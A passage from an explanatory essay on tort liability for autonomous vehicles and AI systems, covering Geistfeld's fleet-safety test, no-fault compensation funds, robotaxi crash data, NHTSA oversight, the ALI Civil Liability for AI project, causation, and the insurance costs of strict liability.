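The passenger's lawyer would probably argue that a car that drives into a parked van has malfunctioned, which would bring back strict liability. In conventional software, an engineer might be able to prove a malfunction by finding a faulty line of code. But Smith and Wansley describe systems in which a single machine learning model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The mistake may then come from the same training that makes the fleet safe on average, and it is hard to say whether the system failed or reached its limits. Geistfeld's July 2026 definition of a malfunction would favor the manufacturer if its warning was adequate.

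### What an average can hide

Critics of net-risk averages object that a fleet can reduce total harm while increasing the danger to some people. In the example, 3.5 of the 4 conventional crashes might injure people in cars and 0.5 might injure pedestrians, while the fleet's figures might be 1.0 and 0.8. The fleet's total is still 1.8, so it passes, but the risk to pedestrians has risen by 60 percent.

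Geistfeld's negligence claim for bystanders answers part of this objection. If pedestrians are worse off because the manufacturer chose gentle braking for its passengers' comfort, they can sue. Their claim is weaker if the manufacturer valued everyone equally but its cameras are bad at recognizing pedestrians, because they would then have to challenge the design itself, and the manufacturer could defend it by pointing to the fleet's average safety.

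The critics also argue that there should be liability when a computer drives in a way that would be negligent for a human. Geistfeld's fleet argument is a reasonable reply when the mistake is rare and nobody knows how to prevent it without causing other mistakes. It is less convincing when the manufacturer knows that its cars keep making the same dangerous mistake and could correct it cheaply. The fleet's good average safety record could hide such a mistake, which would be a defect under the risk-utility test.

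The baseline is also a difficulty, because the average for conventional vehicles includes drunk drivers and old cars. Smith and Wansley put the mean age of American vehicles at more than twelve years. A fleet twice as safe as this average may be much less than twice as safe as a sober driver in a new car.

### Paying victims without proof of a defect

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a plan by Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, Geistfeld's casebook co-author, to avoid these questions through a uniform federal fund. Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance the fund, which would pay for bodily injuries without proof of fault or defect. In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, Rabin explains that crash cases will depend on very complex engineering failures, and that comparing the design with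 a reasonable alternative probably won't help resolve them. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, also favored strict liability for a driverless world in *Driven to Safety* (2017), but without a fund to replace the lawsuits its members bring.

In the invented example, the fund would pay for all 180 crashes, including the one with the van. Geistfeld's fleet test addresses Rabin's worry about proof, because a court can judge the design from crash statistics without examining the software. But the test makes the case easier to decide by leaving many of the victims uncompensated.

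Geistfeld told NYU Law in 2022 that he was "strongly skeptical" that manufacturers should pay for every crash, though he called it a closer question than most people think. He worried in part that this would make the vehicles more expensive and harder to distribute. If the average injury crash in the example costs $20,000 and a car travels 12,000 miles a year, the fund would cost about $430 a year per car. Some of that would replace what owners and passengers already pay for insurance, so the net increase would be smaller. The rest would be the duplicate insurance that Geistfeld has long criticized.

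Geistfeld supported no-fault compensation during the testing period. In a 2018 Time article, he discussed a Senate bill that, by his account, would have abolished tort claims over the testing of driverless cars until federal standards were in place. He argued that if Congress had to limit manufacturers' liability, it should at least make them compensate the people they injured. His model was the 1986 vaccine law, which uses a tax on vaccines to pay victims scheduled amounts if they give up their right to sue. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. Unlike Joshua Brown, who had chosen to use Autopilot, she had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

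A pedestrian hit by a fully tested car, like one hit by a test car, has not agreed to the risk. Geistfeld could answer that a fleet that has passed his test lowers her overall risk, whereas a test car may raise it. That difference is real, but a lower overall risk does not compensate her for her medical bills.

### Twofold, tenfold and the robotaxi record

In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American organization of people whose relatives died or were seriously injured in traffic, called for a much higher standard. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by a newsletter writer who contributed to the proposal, explains that before full commercial deployment a system must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and no worse than them in any single operating environment. Systems that are two or four times safer could run supervised pilot projects. Geistfeld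 would therefore clear a manufacturer of design liability at roughly the safety level where this proposal would allow a supervised pilot.

The proposal also separates safety from liability in a way Geistfeld does not. Even a company that met the tenfold standard would be strictly liable for injuries up to a set amount, and above that amount the law would presume it liable unless it proved otherwise. An industry fund would pay victims immediately. Changing Lanes objects that such a fund could make the safest company subsidize the worst. The same criticism would apply to Abraham and Rabin's fund unless each manufacturer's contribution reflected its crash record.

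A high threshold also leads to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a model of 500 possible futures. Changing Lanes reports its main finding, that deploying vehicles only somewhat better than humans saves more people over thirty years than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The same argument applies to Geistfeld's threshold if NHTSA makes it a condition of sale. A fleet with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles would then have to stay off the market, even though it would prevent 150 of the 400 crashes in the example.

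Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, comfortably passes the twofold test on injuries. Twice as safe means 50 percent fewer crashes, and ten times as safe means 90 percent fewer. Smith and Wansley cite a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, that found significantly fewer crashes involving an injury or an airbag deployment than for conventional vehicles in comparable conditions. By mid-2026, according to Changing Lanes, Waymo was reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over more than 220 million miles. That is between five and six times as safe for injury crashes and about seventeen times as safe for serious-injury crashes. Changing Lanes concludes that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard, but by these figures it does so only for serious-injury crashes.

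The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Smith and Wansley also cite an earlier study by Chen and Shladover, who found 14.1 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for Uber drivers, an improvement of only 9 percent. The law required Waymo to report its crashes, while human drivers often do not report theirs, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage. Still, a regulation that required autonomous vehicles to be "twice as safe" would have to specify which crashes count.

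Deaths are much harder to measure. The United States has about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is less than half that, a fleet would have to drive about 450 million miles without a fatal crash. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study that similarly concludes that proving reliability on deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. No company is likely to drive that far before it starts selling rides.

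Injury data accumulate faster than data on deaths, but the fleet in the example, with 1.8 crashes against a threshold of 2, would still need more than 100 million test miles to show that its result wasn't luck. A fleet with an 82 percent reduction in crashes could show this within a few million miles. Geistfeld's premarket test is therefore practical for injuries if the system is far better than the threshold. The rule that a system must not be worse than humans in any environment is harder to apply, because each environment has much less data. Changing Lanes suggests judging each environment by injuries, insurance claims and unlawful driving instead of deaths.

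### Federal rules in 2026

NHTSA has adopted neither of the regulations that Geistfeld proposed. According to Smith and Wansley, as of early 2026 it had not used its rulemaking power to set a standard for automated driving, and Congress had passed no law specific to the subject. The agency relies on crash reports, which it has required since 2021, and on recalls, which companies often carry out through software updates. In 2025 it relaxed the reporting rules slightly and began to speed up exemptions for vehicles with unconventional designs. Changing Lanes wrote in July 2026 that Congress still had not agreed on oversight and that the agency was withdrawing voluntary safety programs.

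Recalls are hard to reconcile with the fleet test, because a company that ends an NHTSA investigation with a recall declares a defect in one kind of behavior, however good the fleet's average is. Waymo recalled its software after one of its vehicles hit a pickup truck hanging from a tow truck and another hit a telephone pole. An attentive human would probably have avoided both collisions. An injured person's lawyer would want to show the jury that the company had declared a defect.

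In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) proposes that NHTSA build on this kind of monitoring by using the industry's data and simulations to keep revising its safety rules. Continual revision suits software that changes every few months better than a single test before sale does. It also relies on evidence from many vehicles, so it is closer to Geistfeld's approach than a reasonable-driver test is.

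Without a federal standard, a manufacturer can offer its fleet data as a defense, but state courts decide how much weight to give the data, and they may not be receptive. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle caused them.

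## Liability for AI systems and the American Law Institute project

The ALI project has to deal with general-purpose AI systems as well as cars and robots. A driverless car does one job, so its crash rate over millions of miles is a fair measure of its safety. A chatbot may draft a letter, explain a drug dose and operate a website, so no single accident rate can measure its safety across all its uses.

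### How the project began

In the May 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, Geistfeld traced the project to a conference on AI safety that two policy organizations, Carnegie and RAND, hosted in Palo Alto after the release of ChatGPT. The hosts worried that AI companies were neglecting safety and assumed that no legal framework would apply until Washington created one. Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars went to tell them that injured people could already sue. Some people in the industry replied that they would welcome a clearer statement of their obligations, and Geistfeld wrote a proposal for the ALI with Carnegie and people from the industry.

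The ALI's Council approved the project in October 2024. In its announcement, ALI (2024) limited the work to bodily injury and property damage, because copyright, defamation and privacy raise their own doctrinal questions and the ALI has separate projects on them. The current scope therefore excludes purely financial losses, such as savings that a customer loses because of an AI system. The ALI may widen the scope later.

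Geistfeld is drafting the text with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, and about 60 advisers comment on it. The participants listed on ALI's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as judges, practicing lawyers, and Green and Keating, two scholars who have written about Geistfeld's field from different positions. AI companies therefore have a say in a text that may affect their liability. Geistfeld responds that the ALI wants a broad group because a one-sided text would have less influence.

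A draft goes to the advisers and interested members first, then to the Council, and finally to the whole membership for a vote at an annual meeting. Geistfeld expects the project to take at least a decade, although courts sometimes cite drafts before then.

The advisers discussed Preliminary Draft No. 2 on June 26, 2026. According to ALI (2026), it contained five sections of an opening chapter, which now covers AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms, and three sections on whether AI is a product or a service. It did not define a defect, so it did not yet include Geistfeld's remedy for the "perfection tax". None of the drafts that members approved in May 2026 concerned AI. According to the ALI meeting notice *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the advisers would discuss a further preliminary draft on October 30. The text was therefore still at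 the first stage of approval in the autumn, and the positions Geistfeld described in May are his own, not the ALI's.

### When software counts as a product

A person injured by an AI system will usually sue for both negligence and products liability. The court then has to decide whether the system is a product, which requires proof of a defect, or a service, which requires proof of carelessness. For decades courts rarely had to consider this question, because products were tangible objects. Geistfeld mentioned a recent case in which New York's highest court observed that it had never defined "product".

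*Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026) explains that courts long refused to classify algorithms as products. Recent decisions have started to change direction, and some of them separate content from design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the court dismissed the product claims about what a chatbot wrote but allowed those about design features, such as inadequate age verification (Drug and Device Law, 2025).

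Geistfeld thinks this distinction doesn't work for AI, because everything a model produces is information. If information is always a service, nobody could bring a products liability claim over a model's output, however dangerous the model is.

His alternative starts from why physical form used to matter. A manufacturer's safety decisions are fixed in a kettle when it leaves the factory, so a court can judge the kettle without asking how the manufacturer behaved. With a service, the court can judge only the provider's conduct. By this reasoning, a trained model looks much like a product, since its developer's choices are built into it and others can test how it performs. The reasoning applies less well if a company changes its filters every week and decides daily which accounts to suspend, because much of the system's safety then depends on the company's continuing conduct.

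Fixed form alone also can't determine whether information is a product. The text of a book is fixed, yet tort law has never fitted the ideas in a book comfortably into products liability. Geistfeld therefore wants a theory of which kinds of information count as products. The advisers were lukewarm about his first version. In May he was fairly comfortable with the revised version, but he did not say which kinds of information it includes.

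His co-drafter, Ramakrishnan, puts less weight on products liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT. He argues that products liability would not properly cover some of a developer's risky activities, such as storing a model or using it internally, and he considers its special focus on consumers a distortion. Geistfeld built his theory of defects on what informed consumers want, so the two drafters may disagree about how much of the Principles should rest on products liability.

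### Duties along the supply chain

Several companies often contribute to one AI system. One trains the base model. Another may fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialized data, and yet another may add safeguards and offer the result to customers. Engineers call these layers a stack. Geistfeld would give each company the duties that match what it can control:

| Company | What it controls | Its main duty |
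|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | The original training data and the model's architecture | Use representative data and a reasonably safe architecture |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | The specialized data | Choose data that suit the intended use |
| Company that deploys the system | Customers' access and day-to-day use | Monitor for dangerous use |

Geistfeld gives the example of a diagnostic model that its developer trained only on white men. The developer can foresee that the model will perform badly on other patients. A hospital using the model cannot retrain it, so the developer bears the main responsibility. But a hospital that knew of the limitation and used the model on women anyway would also have been careless.

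Duties are harder to assign when a danger comes from the combination of a developer's model and another company's changes to it. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a model on its own sales conversations, and this weakens a safety filter the developer trained into it. The retailer made the change, but perhaps only the developer knows how to test for the damage. A court would need a rule about what the companies have to tell each other. But the developer may not know that the retailer exists if it has released the model for anyone to download.

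Geistfeld is leaving the liability of users for a later phase. He thinks a developer can be liable even when a system behaves unpredictably, as long as the general kind of danger was foreseeable, as when someone asks an unfiltered chatbot how to build a bioweapon.

### The black box and the careful human

Even a developer may be unable to explain why its model produced a particular output. Many tort scholars conclude that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, and that AI companies should therefore be strictly liable. Geistfeld considers this black-box problem real but exaggerated. A jury can't look inside a human defendant's head either, but it can still judge negligence by comparing what he did with what a reasonable person would have done.

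He suggests that courts could judge AI agents the same way when they replace human labor and deal with people. Suppose a pharmacy replaces its order clerk with an AI agent, and the agent sends a patient ten times the prescribed dose. A careful clerk would have noticed the error, so the agent's behavior was unreasonable, and nobody needs to examine the model to show that.

This standard may be stricter than ordinary negligence law, under which liability depends on whether the pharmacy and the developer took enough care in testing and supervising the agent. If the agent itself has to meet the human standard, a company could be liable for the overdose even after testing the agent thoroughly, much as an employer is liable for a careless employee. The standard can also be too lenient. An agent might be able to check a prescription against every known drug interaction within a second, yet it would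 meet the standard by catching only the ones a careful clerk would catch.

Geistfeld rejected a human standard for driverless cars but offered one for labor-saving agents, though only as a plausible starting point. The difference seems to be the purpose of the technology, because he says that labor-saving agents are not designed to make the world safer. He also argues that people can coordinate more easily with an agent that behaves like a reasonable person. Neither reason clearly distinguishes these agents from driverless cars. A robotaxi also replaces a paid worker and has to coordinate with people on the road, and a pharmacy agent that makes half as many mistakes as human clerks makes patients safer.

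His own example came from financial services, where a bad agent usually costs people money and the ALI project does not currently apply. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should extend negligence law to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

Geistfeld expects to need "targeted rules of strict liability" for some cases, those in which the inside of the model matters. Under Ramakrishnan's milder proposal, a victim could take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something very like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful, a defense unavailable under strict liability.

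### Proving causation

A victim must also prove that the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect caused her injury. Geistfeld expects causation to be among the most contentious parts of the project, though as of May he and Ramakrishnan had not yet worked on it in depth. He compares AI models to drugs. Researchers may know that a drug causes cancer in 3 percent of users without knowing why it affects those people and not others.

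Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out a safety check, and injuries among its users rise from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The omission caused a third of the injuries, but nobody can tell which ones. Courts normally require a victim to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused her injury. Each of these victims can show only a 33 percent chance, so the developer pays nothing. If injuries had risen to 5 in 10,000, each victim could show a 60 percent chance. Every victim could then win, including the two in five who would have been injured anyway.

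Geistfeld argues that if nobody can prove causation, the developer in effect has no duty, and that a right without a remedy is a problem under several state constitutions. He also doesn't want to excuse victims from proving their case just because proof is difficult. One compromise is to pay each victim in proportion to the probability of causation, which would be a third of her loss in the first version of the example. Some courts already do something similar when a doctor's delay reduces a patient's chance of survival.

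### Disclosure laws

Victims could prove carelessness more easily if they knew what precautions other developers take. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to disclose the safety measures for their powerful models. Geistfeld says that without such laws, companies tend not to disclose this information until a lawsuit makes them. He wants liability rules to use the disclosures. If one developer publishes an effective safeguard, a court can ask why its competitor did not adopt it, which gives every developer a reason to keep up with the safest. If a valid statute conflicts with tort law, the statute prevails.

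Ramakrishnan worries that tort liability discourages openness. A developer that studies a new danger creates records that a victim's lawyer can later use to show that it knew of the danger. It may therefore prefer not to investigate, although society relies heavily on developers to discover such dangers. He concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. Disclosure laws meet only part of his concern, because a company can disclose all its safety measures without having looked for the dangers they miss.

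### What strict liability adds to the cost of insurance

Under strict enterprise liability, a company would pay for every injury that its AI system caused, which would avoid questions about care and defects. Geistfeld's main argument against it concerns insurance. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that the standard theory leaves out a large cost. According to that theory, a company that has to pay for all injuries will take reasonable precautions, and its liability insurance will compensate the victims efficiently.

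Customers pay for duplicate insurance through higher prices. Strict enterprise liability would greatly increase this cost, because liability insurance would pay for many more injuries that health insurance already covers. Geistfeld accepts that strict enterprise liability might prevent injuries if victims have trouble proving negligence, but the people it is supposed to protect are worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

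In an invented example of the comparison, an AI product causes 100 injuries under negligence, each costing $100,000, and 20 of them lead to liability. Under strict liability, every remaining injury leads to liability. Each liability case adds $60,000 in insurance costs.

| | Negligence, 100 injuries | Strict liability, still 100 injuries | Strict liability, 70 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from injuries | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $7.0 million |
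| Added insurance costs | $1.2 million | $6.0 million | $4.2 million |
| Total | $11.2 million | $16.0 million | $11.2 million |

The totals are equal when strict liability prevents 30 injuries, so it pays only if it prevents more than 30. More generally, let *L* be the loss from an injury, *d* the added insurance cost of a liability case, and *q* the share of injuries that lead to liability under negligence. Strict liability then has to prevent a share of injuries greater than

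*d*(1 − *q*) / (*L* + *d*)

The result depends heavily on the $60,000 figure. If it were $20,000, strict liability would be worth its added cost once it prevented 14 injuries. The added cost should be lower for victims without health insurance, because the company's payment doesn't duplicate any insurance coverage. It should also be lower if a health insurer can recover what it spent from the victim's damages and then charges lower premiums.

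Strict liability has to prevent more injuries when negligence is harder to prove. If 60 of the 100 victims could win under negligence, it would only have to prevent more than 15 injuries, because most of the duplicate insurance would already exist. If none could win, it would have to prevent at least 38. But a company that never loses a negligence case has little financial reason to be careful, so strict liability would probably also prevent more injuries in that situation, though the insurance argument cannot be used to estimate how many.

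The example leaves out the company's spending on precautions. If preventing the injuries cost $1 million, the threshold would rise from 30 to a little over 36. The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Under negligence, 80 victims receive nothing from the company, which may matter far more to those without insurance than to those with good coverage.

### Two replies from insurance scholars

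Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about whether AI liability can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect more policies to cover such losses expressly. Cyber insurance also started with small amounts of specialized cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

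Insurers' recent behavior supports this only in part. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. Other insurers are developing policies specifically for AI. The exclusions would reduce the AI coverage that companies now get at no separate charge, but would also create customers for the new policies.

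Abraham and Sharkey expect that companies will be able to buy insurance against AI liability. Even if they are right, that does not answer Geistfeld's main question, which is whether customers should have to pay for that insurance when they already have their own. Much of the insurance companies buy could still duplicate their customers' cover. The prediction weakens a different objection to strict liability, that insurers would refuse to cover it.

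Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) challenges Geistfeld more directly by proposing that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems. Logue points out that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid those products or demand safer ones. He therefore sees health insurance as a reason for enterprise liability, while Geistfeld sees it as a reason against. Health insurance reduces both victims' need for compensation and the pressure on companies to make their products safe. Which effect matters more depends on how many injuries the added liability would prevent.

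Logue supports enterprise liability only where the company is best placed to reduce the risk and where accidents are independent enough for insurers to cover. He thinks physical injuries from AI meet these conditions but investment losses don't, because a market crash hurts everyone at once. General-purpose models may be a harder case than he acknowledges, since thousands of products can share a base model and therefore the same flaw.

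He would also replace lawsuits over these injuries with a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation, in which an agency awards fixed benefits. This could greatly change the result in the invented example. If an agency claim added $20,000 in insurance costs while a negligence suit still added $60,000, the scheme would pay for itself once it prevented seven injuries. But victims might receive less than full damages and would lose the state tort claims that the ALI project is trying to clarify.

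Henderson (2026) raises a further objection to blanket strict liability for AI in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, arguing that no current theory of tort law could justify different rules for harms from AI than for other harms. Logue avoids this objection because he would apply his conditions to any product or service that causes physical harm. Geistfeld's reply about duplicate insurance also applies well beyond AI, and he made it about ordinary products long before he turned to AI.
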